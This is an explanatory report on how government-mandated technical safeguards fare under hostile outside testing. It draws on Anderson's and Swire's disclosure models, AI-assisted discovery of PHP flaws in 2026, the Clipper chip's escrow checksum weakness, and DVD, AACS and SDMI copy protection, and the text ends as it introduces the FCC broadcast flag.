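# Designing government-mandated AI safeguards to withstand hostile public scrutiny

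## What a mandated safeguard is, and how outsiders test it

A mandated safeguard is a technical protection that a law, regulation or binding government standard requires a product to contain. Over the past three decades, governments have sought or required wiretap access in telephones, content filters on home computers and age checks on websites. In artificial intelligence (AI), European Union law now requires hidden marks on AI-generated content, and a bill close to passage in the United States would require location checks for exported AI chips.

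These safeguards attract hostile scrutiny, which is examination by people who want to show that a safeguard fails. They include critics of the law, academic researchers, commercial rivals, and attackers who want to get past the protection.

A safeguard can survive hostile public scrutiny in three ways: testers may find no serious flaw, the maker may repair the flaws they find, or the requirement may keep its political support whatever they find. In the third case, the law stays in force even though the safeguard may no longer work. A legislature can also drop a technically sound safeguard because voters dislike it.

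A lack of known flaws is evidence that a safeguard is secure only to the extent that people have looked for them. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gives an example in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Banks had used specialized cryptographic processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had taken any interest in the devices. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more followed, and Anderson judged that they had left the technology largely ineffective.

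To survive by repair, a safeguard must be renewable, meaning that it can be fixed or replaced after someone has broken it in the field. Operators can change a web service overnight, which is impossible for a circuit in a chip that customers already own.

A safeguard can also fail with no attacker involved. One such failure is a false positive, a harmless item or person that the safeguard wrongly flags, such as a medical photograph that a filter blocks as pornography. Small error rates matter at national scale. A filter that checks a billion items a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000 produces 10,000 false positives daily.

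### The tools of outside testing

Whether a safeguard has failed depends on what its designers promised. A threat model specifies whom a safeguard must resist, with what access and resources, and what counts as failure. An age check built to stop a curious ten-year-old may be no use against adults who sell verified accounts to children. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that the threats a threat model excludes matter as much as those it covers. Anyone who thinks of a new threat should be able to tell from the threat model whether the system is meant to resist it. Without a threat model, a safeguard's maker and a critic can watch the same demonstration and disagree about whether the safeguard failed.

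Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers in 1883, wanted a system that the enemy could steal without causing trouble. An ordinary door lock works this way, since every locksmith knows the mechanism and only the cut of the key is private. The principle is also practical, because an owner can change a key in minutes but needs years to change a design. A maker that accepts it can publish an open specification, which is a description complete enough for outsiders to analyse or rebuild the safeguard.

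Before release, a government can set a red-team period, a fixed time in which testers try to defeat a safeguard. For example, it might give invited testers six weeks to get past a new age check with borrowed documents. It can also commission a white-box examination, in which experts receive the source code, the documents and a working copy. A few invited cryptographers had similar access to the secret cipher in the Clipper chip, the US government's 1993 telephone chip designed to allow wiretaps. After release, testing can continue through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting confirmed flaws. Swiss law requires one for internet voting.

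In coordinated disclosure, people who find a flaw report it to the maker first and publish it after an agreed time for repair, such as 90 days. The time limit is there because makers stall. Anderson recalls one vendor that spent the whole grace period arguing over which department was to blame.

A legal safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or prosecution. For example, a company may publish a promise not to sue anyone who tests its product within stated rules. Without a safe harbour, the law can be used to stop researchers from disclosing flaws. In February 2003 Citibank won an injunction against reports of cash-machine flaws that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. They had hurried to publish their findings in the days before the hearing, and readers downloaded the technical report more than 110,000 times.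 Hall and colleagues note that even some bounty programmes invite research that their own terms forbid. They add that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools discourage the study of flaws, and that some researchers have been told to redact their findings.

### What a mandate changes

Ordinary advice about product security assumes that customers want the protection and can switch products if it is bad. Neither assumption holds under a mandate. A mandate also tends to put the same design, or a few close variants, into every product on the market, so a way to defeat the safeguard in one product works in all of them.

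Unwilling users also test safeguards energetically. In the early 1990s Sky-TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and students in Germany could no longer watch it legally. Anderson reports that they put considerable energy into breaking the encryption. Designers of a safeguard that keeps millions of people from something they want should expect the same, and their threat model should include those people as well as criminals and foreign states.

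Deadlines are another problem, even for commercial software. Anderson describes how Microsoft ranked bugs by severity and relaxed its standard as the shipping date approached, so serious bugs found late could ship with the product. A legislature usually sets its deadline before anyone knows how testing will go, and changing it may require passing another act.

A mandated safeguard is also harder to withdraw. In Anderson's experience, managers sometimes hold back a repair because it would undercut assurances they have given their bosses. Ministers have given similar assurances to voters, and by then suppliers have built to the standard. The law can also encourage makers to keep their designs secret. Anderson's example is the EU directive on electronic signatures, which made cardholders liable for security failures and so gave everyone else in the supply chain a reason to prefer obscure designs.

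### The dispute over openness

Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under reasonable assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. This challenges the intuition that the maker of such a safeguard should keep its workings secret because publishing them helps attackers. It also challenges security researchers' usual reply that publishing helps defenders more.

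The argument comes from the study of how software grows more reliable with testing. Suppose a product has many bugs, and bug *i* shows itself in any one random test with a small probability E_i. The chance that it is still undetected after t tests is about e^(−E_i·t). Testers find the common bugs early, and a long tail of rare ones remains. At any moment the failures come mostly from bugs whose own average time to failure is around t, because testers have already removed the easier ones and the harder ones almost never appear. Adding up what remains gives a failure rate of

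E ≈ K/t

where K reflects the initial quality of the code. Progress is slow: twice the testing only halves the failure rate, and a product that should run 10,000 hours between failures needs about 10,000 hours of testing.

If the system is closed, each bug becomes λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. If the maker tested with full access and only the attackers face the closed version, the attackers' success rate falls to K/(λt). But if the friendly testers also had only the closed version, t hours of their testing removed only as many bugs as t/λ hours of open testing would have. The two λs then cancel, and the attackers' success rate is K/t again.

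One objection is that a maker can let only its own staff see the source code. Anderson replies that the staff are few, while a large commercial product may have tens of thousands of outside testers, whose combined effort soon exceeds the staff's early work even if λ is as high as 100. This reply is weaker for a specialised mandated safeguard with hardly any friendly outside testers, where secrecy would give the defender an advantage of roughly λ. With λ at 3 to 5, though, a determined opponent can make up the difference by working three to five times as long.

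The result applies only when there are enough bugs for statistics to be meaningful. It also assumes that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that people find them at random, and that the maker fixes each one as soon as it is found. Mandated safeguards fit these assumptions poorly. A safeguard may have one fatal design mistake rather than the dozens or hundreds of bugs the model assumes. Its flaws may be related, as they seem to have been in the bank processors, where the first published attack led quickly to others. Testers also don't search at random. Anderson observes that evaluators paid by the vendor tend to miss flaws that hostile outsiders, from competitors to students seeking recognition, find once the product is on sale. Repair is also slow. By one account, IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them.

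Very rare bugs favour the attacker. Anderson gives the extreme case of a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to appear. An attacker needs only one of them and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who puts in a million hours has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of having removed the bug the attacker found. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher whom Anderson cites, concluded from similar reasoning that if flaws are unrelated, publishing and fixing them may do net harm, because patched systems become barely safer while unpatched ones become trivial to attack.

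Anderson's theorem shifts the argument from openness in general to the conditions under which open and closed systems are not equivalent. He says he has not proved that they are always equivalent.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to list the conditions under which disclosure helps security. He started from the conflict between the computer experts' slogan that there is no security through obscurity and the military's that loose lips sink ships. In his model, disclosure helps both attackers and defenders, and it improves security when defenders gain more. The balance depends on the number of attacks, how much an attacker learns from each, whether attackers share what they learn, and how easily the defender can change the defence between attacks. The model ranks these factors as high or low without numbers, which led Shostack + Friends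 Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) to call it "semi-mathematical".

Secrecy helps a military defender who hides a pit under leaves, because the pit works on the first intruder, who may not return to warn the others. It does much less for software sold in shops, since an attacker can buy a copy, try a thousand attacks in private and post the successful one online. Most mandated safeguards are much closer to the software than to the pit, so keeping their design secret doesn't help for long. Secrecy stays useful for longer when it covers details that the defender can change every week, or surveillance, which depends on the target not knowing about it.

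Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's view that computer and physical security do not differ in kind, pointing out that people notice a stolen chair but may never notice a hacked computer. The point is fair, but Swire's model can account for it, because defenders who do not know about an attack cannot change the defence in response. If anything, the objection strengthens the case for outside testers, who report what they find. Swire's later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), separated the security effects of disclosure from its effects on competition. A company may refuse to publish a design because rivals would copy it, so the refusal alone is poor evidence that publication would be dangerous.

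Hall and colleagues apply the debate about secrecy to AI. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on concealment as the main defence and to its side effects, since outsiders cannot correct mistakes they cannot see. They also argue that people who cannot opt out of a technology, and will never understand how it works, need public mechanisms of trust such as certification and independent testing. Users of a mandated safeguard are largely in that position. The evidence is weaker than security professionals' confidence might suggest, and Hall and colleagues acknowledge that much of it lies in folklore and institutional memory. They also repeat the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code improves security only if people actually study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

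### Cheaper probing: the PHP flaws of October 2026

Much of this literature dates from a time when finding a serious flaw took a specialist weeks or months. AI tools have reduced the work required. The clearest public example so far involves PHP, the free programming language used by about 70% of websites. No law requires PHP, but like a mandated safeguard, it is widespread, hard to avoid and awkward to change.

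This chronology comes mostly from The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A developer saw the first signs of a problem in 2024 while fixing another one found by an outside audit. Nobody could show a practical attack. Every proposed repair had drawbacks, the security team worked by consensus, and the work stalled and restarted for months. On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit under an OpenAI programme. On August 11 it reported that the old problem let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and Google's Wiz team reported it on August 24. Because both August 11 reports had ties to OpenAI, their timing is weaker evidence than it looks, but it still suggests that a flaw one group can find with these tools will not stay private for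 long.

How much credit the AI deserves is in dispute. OpenAI presented the find as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif said it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Easy probing also produces many bad reports, and the effort needed to find flaws has fallen much faster than the effort needed to check them. Between July 1 and the October release, the PHP security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict.

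The finders and the Foundation kept the details private for ten weeks while they prepared fixes with large web hosts. On October 20, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. PHP brought the emergency fixes forward to October 21. By then, European and British cyber agencies had advised organisations to take systems offline, and many sites were already down.

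*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) called the coordinated disclosure process a model that broke down at the critical moment. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) judged that it had worked, since the biggest hosts had their fixes in time. Both have a point, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attack attempts to October 17, before the public leak, so probably either the details had already got out or someone had found the flaws independently.

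The feared wave of mass break-ins had not appeared by the end of October, though smaller attacks did real damage. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes at least six successful attacks seen by one security firm, and a targeted campaign that another firm said had compromised 24 firewalls. Whittaker attributes the absence of mass break-ins to the private distribution of fixes and also to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. We therefore can't infer much from this case about how the next one will go. In November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that an October fix had only partly repaired, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

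In Anderson's terms, AI gives both sides much more testing time, and defenders benefit only if they fix what they find. PHP's code was open to everyone, and its developers had noticed the problem two years earlier, but they lacked a way to agree on a repair and enough people to make it. A government that mandates a safeguard can expect a similar volume of reports, and it needs to know beforehand who will read them and who has the authority to change the design.

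Five questions apply to each of the nine cases that follow:

1. What did the safeguard have to do, and against whom?
2. Who could inspect it, and when?
3. What did they find?
4. Could the maker repair it?
5. What became of the requirement?

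## The Clipper chip: wiretap access built into a secret design

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls, and the US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative. The White House announced it in April 1993. Anyone could have strong encryption, provided that the government kept a copy of the key, an arrangement called key escrow. The chip built to provide it was called Clipper, and people still bring it up in arguments about tracking AI chips.

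Clipper was never strictly a mandate. The law professor Michael Froomkin explains in *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996) that Congress had given the executive no power over private encryption, so officials tried to use the government's buying power instead. They would issue a federal standard, buy the devices in bulk, and wait for everyone who dealt with the government to buy compatible ones. Export law also helped them, because strong encryption counted as a munition and rarely got a licence, while escrowed products could get one. The designers therefore had to plan for unwilling users, just as they would have under a mandate.

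### How the escrow worked

Every Clipper chip contained Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. The existing federal standard, DES, had a 56-bit key, so Skipjack had 2^24 (about 17 million) times as many possible keys. Each chip also held a 32-bit unit number, its own unit key, and a family key shared by all the chips. Tamper-resistant packaging protected these secrets from anyone who opened the chip.

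Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown computer scientist who reviewed the system, and Miles Smid, who managed it, describe the handling of the keys in *Key Escrowing Today*. When technicians programmed a chip, a computer generated the unit key as two components:

unit key = component 1 ⊕ component 2

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of the key is 1 where the components differ and 0 where they match. Anyone holding only one component knows nothing about the key. One component went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and the other to a Treasury office.

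At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key to encrypt the conversation. Each chip then sent the other a Law Enforcement Access Field of 128 bits, which contained:

- the session key, encrypted under the sender's unit key (80 bits)
- the sender's unit number (32 bits)
- a checksum (16 bits)

The chip encrypted all of this under the family key before sending it. Police with a wiretap order could then decrypt the call in four steps:

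1. They intercepted the call and used the family key to open the access field and read the unit number.
2. They sent the number to both escrow agencies, with proof of their legal authority.
3. Each agency released its component, and a special processor combined the two into the unit key.
4. The unit key unlocked the session key, and the session key unlocked the call.

The scheme would fail if a caller left out the access field or sent a false one, so the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field. But without the sender's unit key, the chip could not distinguish a real encrypted session key from random bits. It could check only a 16-bit checksum computed from the session key and other data that both chips had, so enforcement of the whole policy depended on that checksum.

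### What the outside experts reviewed

The President had promised that respected outside experts would see the secret cipher and report publicly. Five accepted, and they met for three days in June 1993 and three in July. In their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (1993), Brickell, Denning and colleagues found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by a shortcut, or by trying every key within 30 to 40 years. They acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they mostly examined how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and added some tests of their own. One of the five worked for AT&T and was helping to put the chip into its telephone at the time.

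The panel also heard briefings on the access field and looked at the chip's resistance to tampering. But parts of the escrow system were still being designed, so it left everything except the cipher to its final report. The public assurance of July 1993 therefore covered only the cipher, which protected Clipper's users, and not the part of the system that protected the wiretap.

NIST still relied on that assurance when it adopted the standard the following February. Its notice, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), reports 320 public comments. Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals were hostile, but 225 came through the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, so the total partly reflects the group's organising. Many commenters complained that they had too little information to judge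 the system, and a member of NIST's own advisory board called the proposal "content-free". NIST replied that independent experts had examined the algorithm.

Brickell and colleagues also concluded that Skipjack would remain strong if its design became public, but that the design still had to be kept secret. Anyone who knew it could build a device that worked with Clipper telephones without giving the police access. The cipher therefore satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle, but the escrow feature depended on the chip's design staying secret. NIST reported an estimate that the chip's packaging would protect the design for only one to four years against specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million.

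### The 16-bit checksum

The NSA gave Blaze a prototype of a related product, a plug-in card that used the same escrow method for email and files, and agreed that he could publish what he found. Blaze asked how the card stopped people from using the cipher without the escrow, while most critics were asking whether to trust the government or the cipher. He worked entirely through the card's ordinary interface, without opening the chip or learning any classified details.

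A checksum of n bits has 2^n possible values, so a random string passes the check once in 2^n attempts on average. For 16 bits that is once in 65,536. The card would check as many attempts as its user liked, at about 38 milliseconds each, so Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, calculated that a forgery would take about 42 minutes. The other party's device would accept it, and a wiretapper who opened it would find only random bits. The work can also be divided among several cards. At the speed Blaze measured, longer checksums would have changed the picture as follows:

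| Checksum length | Possible values | Average time, one card | Average time, 60 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 42 minutes | 42 seconds |
| 24 bits | 16.8 million | 7 days | 3 hours |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 5 years | 1 month |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 22 billion years | 370 million years |

Blaze thought that either 32 or 64 bits would make the search infeasible. But he also expected that direct access to the chip might be several orders of magnitude faster than going through the card, which weakens the case for 32 bits. A thousandfold gain would cut the 32-bit search from five years to two days.

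The designers had known about the weakness. A NIST fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) circulated as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, explains why the checksum had only 16 bits. Industry at first opposed any checksum, because a transmission error in the field could spoil a call, and accepted one only if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key needed 80 bits, and the unit number had grown from 25 to 32 so that several manufacturers could make chips. That left 16 bits for the checksum. Each choice is reasonable alone, but together they gave the least space to the only part of the field that could make an unwilling user comply.

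Outsiders could have caught this using only the length of the checksum, which was already public. Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with pointing out the possible weakness in a public newsgroup on January 27, 1994, 13 days before the government published the final standard.

The flaw was awkward to repair because a longer access field would have meant re-engineering the chips and the software around them. Blaze suggested the simpler change of leaving 16 bits of the encrypted session key out of the field and giving the space to the checksum. Police would then have had to try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, which he thought would add a few seconds at most. The NSA preferred to change how later cards behaved. Denning and Smid mention a counter that could pause or lock a card after too many faulty fields. Blaze had warned that such a limit lets an adversary disable someone else's device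 by sending it noise.

### NIST's defence

The story reached the front page in June 1994. Denning told The New York Times (1994) that the flaw did not undermine Clipper, though it was "good to know what the vulnerabilities are". NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* declared that the project had met its "basic design objective". NIST said government researchers had known and accepted that a user could nullify the access feature, but only with substantial time and trouble. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow.

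Part of this is right. Blaze agreed that his finding did not expose users' conversations and that 42 minutes was far too long to set up a telephone call. AT&T's telephone also gave its owner no way to test forged fields.

The defence is poor for everything other than live calls. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) covered fax and computer data sent over telephone lines as well as voice, and a delay matters much less there. Blaze built a test program for encrypted files in which the user would hardly notice the search. According to the standard, the checksum was meant to ensure that the field "has not been modified, deleted or replaced in an unauthorized manner", and it failed to do so. Users would not have needed much effort either, since one programmer could write the modified software and thousands of people could install it. Yair Frankel and Moti Yung later reported further attacks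 on the actual Clipper design in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, so a longer checksum might not have been enough.

NIST's remark about simpler alternatives is true, but it is an argument against the whole scheme. Commenters had already objected that criminals were unlikely to use a telephone the government had said it could tap. The government could have defended a more limited threat model, in which Clipper would catch people who used whatever telephone was at hand and made no effort to hide. Police do catch many criminals that way. If the government had published that aim in 1993, Blaze's result would hardly have counted as a failure, though the public might have asked whether the aim justified the cost and the risk to everyone else's keys.

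### The cipher after declassification

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. The cipher scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. Within a day of its release, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had an attack on a version cut down to 16 rounds. Within months, they and Alex Biryukov had reached 31 rounds with a method only slightly faster than trying every key. That left a margin of only one round, but a 2009 paper confirmed that no attack on the full cipher was then known, and the panel's main conclusion has held up. NIST withdrew the standard in 2015, ostensibly because the government no longer approved Skipjack, according to *The US government bids adieu to Clipper Chip*.

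Secret design therefore does not always produce bad security. Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, was just as secret as the enforcement feature, but the cipher lasted. A likely reason is the testing each received. Brickell and colleagues report that the NSA had dozens of people trying to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year, and revised the design in response. NIST's account of the access field describes a negotiation over space, in which resistance to evasion was one of four considerations. Hostile testing inside a large agency can evidently work if the agency tests the right component. The government later moved to open competitions for its ciphers.

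### What ended the scheme

Hardly anyone bought Clipper, and AT&T was the only company to make a full product. According to a government briefing published by the privacy group EPIC (1993), AT&T was producing 9,000 of the devices for government purchase. The Clipper model sold for more than $1,000. Blaze reports in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, his notes on the hardware, that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. NIST had estimated that the escrow facility would cost $16 million a year to run. Spread over 9,000 telephones, that is about $1,800 each per year, although the estimate assumed a much bigger market.

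The plug-in card, renamed Fortezza, did better. Froomkin reports that the US military's messaging system adopted it, with a projected two million users. Escrow was acceptable where the government was the customer and could issue the equipment to its own staff.

The chip and the policy ended at different times, which matters for deciding why each ended. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* describes the chip as defunct by 1996. The administration kept pursuing the policy, first with software whose keys private companies would hold, and then under the name "key recovery". In October 1996 it offered companies an export licence for 56-bit encryption if they promised to build key recovery into later products. The effort petered out in late 1997. In January 2000 the government relaxed its export rules, and Diffie and Landau (2000) note in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*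 that industry regarded this as a victory.

In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Craig Jarvis and Keith Martin of Royal Holloway, University of London, tried to establish why key escrow failed. In early 2021 they interviewed 11 participants, including officials, lobbyists and activists. They conclude that the decisive factor was industry's argument that foreign customers would refuse products to which the US government held the keys. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Events abroad supported the argument in 1997, when the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it outright.

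The study gives less weight to the other explanations:

- **The flaw.** None of the 11 called it decisive, and the policy outlived Blaze's paper by about three years.
- **Public opposition.** Stewart Baker, the NSA's former top lawyer, doubted that privacy groups could have won alone, but thought them formidable in alliance with Silicon Valley.
- **The courts.** In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is protected speech, which threatened the export rules. McConnell said that briefings to senior officials never mentioned such cases.
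- **Conflict within government.** An earlier study by Pednekar-Magal and Shields had emphasised the threat of a revolt in Congress. But Congress was deadlocked, and none of the rival encryption bills passed.

Jarvis and Martin's findings call for caution. They approached 55 people, but only 11 took part, and those 11 were recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed with the rest and thought that the court rulings and the public outcry mattered most. Baker said that nobody had looked closely at industry's claim about foreign markets, so the claim may have prevailed without being true. Jarvis and Martin also play down the flaw, partly because they say the NSA trusted Blaze with a prototype card after he found it. By Blaze's account, he found the flaw using that card.

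The study's conclusion is still probably right about the policy, but it explains the chip's failure less well. Clipper telephones were already failing in American shops before the OECD or the European Commission had taken a position. Blaze's simpler explanation is that Clipper required people to buy special hardware when software was making encryption nearly free. The growing store of keys would also have been a tempting target for spies. He thinks escrow would probably have failed even with a sound enforcement mechanism. That view deserves some credence because it plays down the importance of his own discovery, which he had every reason to exaggerate.

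The need for Clipper was also less urgent than its sponsors had said. Denning, who had advised the FBI and defended the chip in public, told Jarvis and Martin that the bureau "was not having all that much trouble dealing with crypto". According to Blaze's reading of the official report, police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, a decade after the government relaxed the export rules, and the encryption never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could usually find an unencrypted copy, or the key, on a computer. Baker maintains that the NSA was right about the danger and that the damage from strong encryption is only now appearing.

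## Copy protection for discs and music: a public challenge and a legal threat

Copy protection has to let the buyer play a film but not copy it. A player must decrypt an encrypted film to show it, so the keys sit in a machine that the customer owns and can study for years. Clipper's designers also had to plan for unwilling users, but they could put their secrets in a tamper-resistant chip, whereas film studios licensed players that were ordinary programs on home computers.

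Kerckhoffs's principle helps less than usual here, because copy protection gives the opponent the key in a disguised form. One successful attack is also enough, because a buyer who takes a player apart can post a program or a decrypted film for everyone else. Most buyers don't want to do this, but the threat model has to cover the most capable owner anywhere in the world.

No US law required the scrambling on DVDs, its successor on Blu-ray discs, or the music industry's watermarks. The film industry imposed its systems by contract, requiring companies to accept a licence to get the keys needed to make a player. Congress protected such systems in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1201, as the Federal Register (2024) summarises it, generally bans circumvention, or getting around a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Even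 a weak system can qualify. In 2000 a federal court in New York applied the ban to the DVD system, which outsiders had already broken.

### DVD scrambling and its successor

The Content Scramble System (CSS) protected DVDs with a secret cipher and 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for 1990s computers to search. In 1999 outsiders worked out the cipher and released a program that unscrambled DVDs. The studios had no practical remedy, because CSS had no working way to withdraw a compromised key and millions of discs and players were already in people's homes.

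The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) followed in 2006 on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. Its consortium published the specification and chose 128-bit AES, a public cipher that was already a US government standard. Trying every key would take 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as long as for CSS.

AACS also made keys revocable. Each player holds a set of device keys, and each disc carries data called a media key block. The player uses both to work out the film's key. If a player's device keys leak, the consortium can press new discs with a media key block that doesn't work with those keys.

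The block has to shut out a few players without listing all the others, which may number in the billions. AACS treats the players as the leaves of a tree, and each entry in the block allows every player on one branch except those on a smaller branch within it. Shutting out one player in a billion takes a single entry, and shutting out *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1. The block therefore grows with the number of compromised players, not the number sold.

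The published cipher held up, but the software players were the weak point because they had to keep keys in memory that a computer's owner could inspect. Critics had expected AACS to be broken. In January 2006, before the first discs went on sale, Jon Lech Johansen, who had helped to break CSS, predicted that it would happen by the end of that year or the beginning of the next. In February 2007, a key that opened every AACS disc released up to then appeared online.

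In April 2007 the consortium revoked the keys of two popular software players, which would have been impossible with CSS, and their users had to install hardened versions to watch new films. The next generation of discs was due on May 22, but outsiders had defeated its protection by May 17. Of the later generations, one in April 2008 lasted five days, one that August was defeated on the day of release, and two from the following autumn each lasted about six months. The consortium was still issuing new blocks in 2022.

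Renewability therefore protected new films for anywhere from no time to several months, which could be useful to the studios if most of a film's sales come early. Renewability did not protect discs already sold, whose contents never change, or copies already online. It also harmed honest customers, who lost access to new films until they updated. Legal notices were little help once a key was public. A 128-bit key is only 32 characters long when written down, and the news site Digg stopped deleting posts containing one such key after its users revolted.

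It is hard to say how much openness contributed, because AACS changed the secrecy, key length and revocation all at once. Publishing the design probably spared AACS a weak cipher, but the players still belonged to the people it was meant to restrict.

### The Secure Digital Music Initiative's challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, kept its designs secret but invited the public to attack them between September 15 and October 8, 2000. The challenge covered six technologies. Four were watermarks, which are slight, inaudible changes to a recording that carry information.

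The fullest account is *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, a team led by Edward Felten of Princeton University that took part in the challenge. According to the paper, the watermarks were apparently meant to screen out compressed music, because people usually compressed songs before sharing them online. Compression damages a fragile watermark but not a robust one, so a player could refuse a song if it found the robust watermark intact and the fragile one damaged.

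For each watermark, SDMI supplied three files: a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a different song with it. Testers had to produce a version of the third file that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. They could submit attempts to an SDMI server, which reported whether each one had succeeded. They received no documentation, and no software for adding or detecting marks.

SDMI offered a small cash payment, shared among everyone who broke a given technology. To collect it, participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement giving up all rights to discuss their findings. Felten's team declined the money and kept the right to publish.

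The server confirmed that the team had defeated all four watermarks. SDMI then had expert listeners, known as "golden ears", check whether the altered music still sounded good enough. Both of the team's entries against one watermark passed. For the rest, Craver and colleagues acknowledge some debate about sound quality, but were confident they could do better with more samples.

The other two technologies were meant to stop people from assembling their own CDs out of tracks from different places, and the challenge barely tested either. One relied on a short, quiet extra track that authenticated the disc's table of contents. Its server rejected every submission as "invalid", including the correct examples SDMI had supplied. The team reported the fault, but SDMI never fixed it.

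The samples still gave some evidence of a weak design. The extra track seemed to carry only 16 bits of information, the same length as Clipper's checksum, and may effectively have carried fewer. Among 100 samples, two pairs had matching values. If all 65,536 values were equally likely, the chance of two or more matches would be about 1 in 400. With only about 2,900 possible values, the chance would be about 1 in 2. But the organisers may have planted the matches to monitor testers' progress, so this evidence is only suggestive.

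For the last technology, SDMI provided a server but no music at all, and the team decided not to analyse it.

Suppose that nobody had broken anything. SDMI could have announced that its technology had withstood a public attack, but the announcement would have meant very little, for several reasons:

- **Time.** Testers had 23 days, and the agreement they clicked through to get the files barred them from using the files afterwards. A pirate would have years and would ignore the agreement. The team heard hints that the last technology might be vulnerable, but only after the challenge had closed.
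- **Information.** In all six cases testers had less to work with than a real infringer would have. Anyone who bought an SDMI player could study a working detector at home.
- **The definition of success.** Testers had to remove a robust mark. A real attacker could leave it alone and restore the fragile one, which the server did not accept as a win.
- **The prize.** SDMI paid for silence, so a successful tester who took the money could not warn the public.

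The technology was also less secret than it seemed. After working out the general method behind one watermark, the team searched patent records and found a published patent that appeared to describe it.

If a few academics could defeat four watermarks in three weeks with so little information, a determined pirate who had a player to test would probably have managed it too. A challenge of this kind can expose a weak safeguard, but passing one is little evidence that a safeguard is strong. Limits on what testers could publish caused arguments again in 2019, when Switzerland opened an internet voting system to public attack.

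### The threat against Felten's team

The team submitted its paper to an academic workshop on information hiding, due to meet in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On April 9, Matthew Oppenheim, the SDMI Foundation's secretary and lawyer, wrote to Felten. According to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, Oppenheim warned that disclosing anything learned from the challenge, in which SDMI had invited the public to attack its technology, would breach the click-through agreement and "could subject you and your research team to actions" under the DMCA, which bans circumvention of copy protection.

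On April 26 Felten told the workshop that the team would not present its paper, although the peer reviewers had "enthusiastically recommended" it. By then the letter had leaked and several websites had copied it. One of them also carried the whole paper, so the threat stopped the presentation but did not keep the findings secret.

In June the researchers asked a federal court to declare that they could publish. The recording industry replied that it had never intended to sue, and the judge later dismissed the case, which left the legal question unsettled. Scott Craver presented the paper that August at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this only a partial victory, because the organisations that had tried to quash the paper would probably keep trying.

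SDMI's members had announced in May that they could not agree to adopt any of the screening technologies. The challenge must have made agreement harder, but the consortium also had to reconcile record companies with electronics makers whose customers wanted unrestricted players.

### The broadcast flag

The US government briefly mandated copy protection for digital television. In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered manufacturers to build receivers that limited copying when the signal contained a marker called a "broadcast flag". The rule was due to take effect in July 2005.

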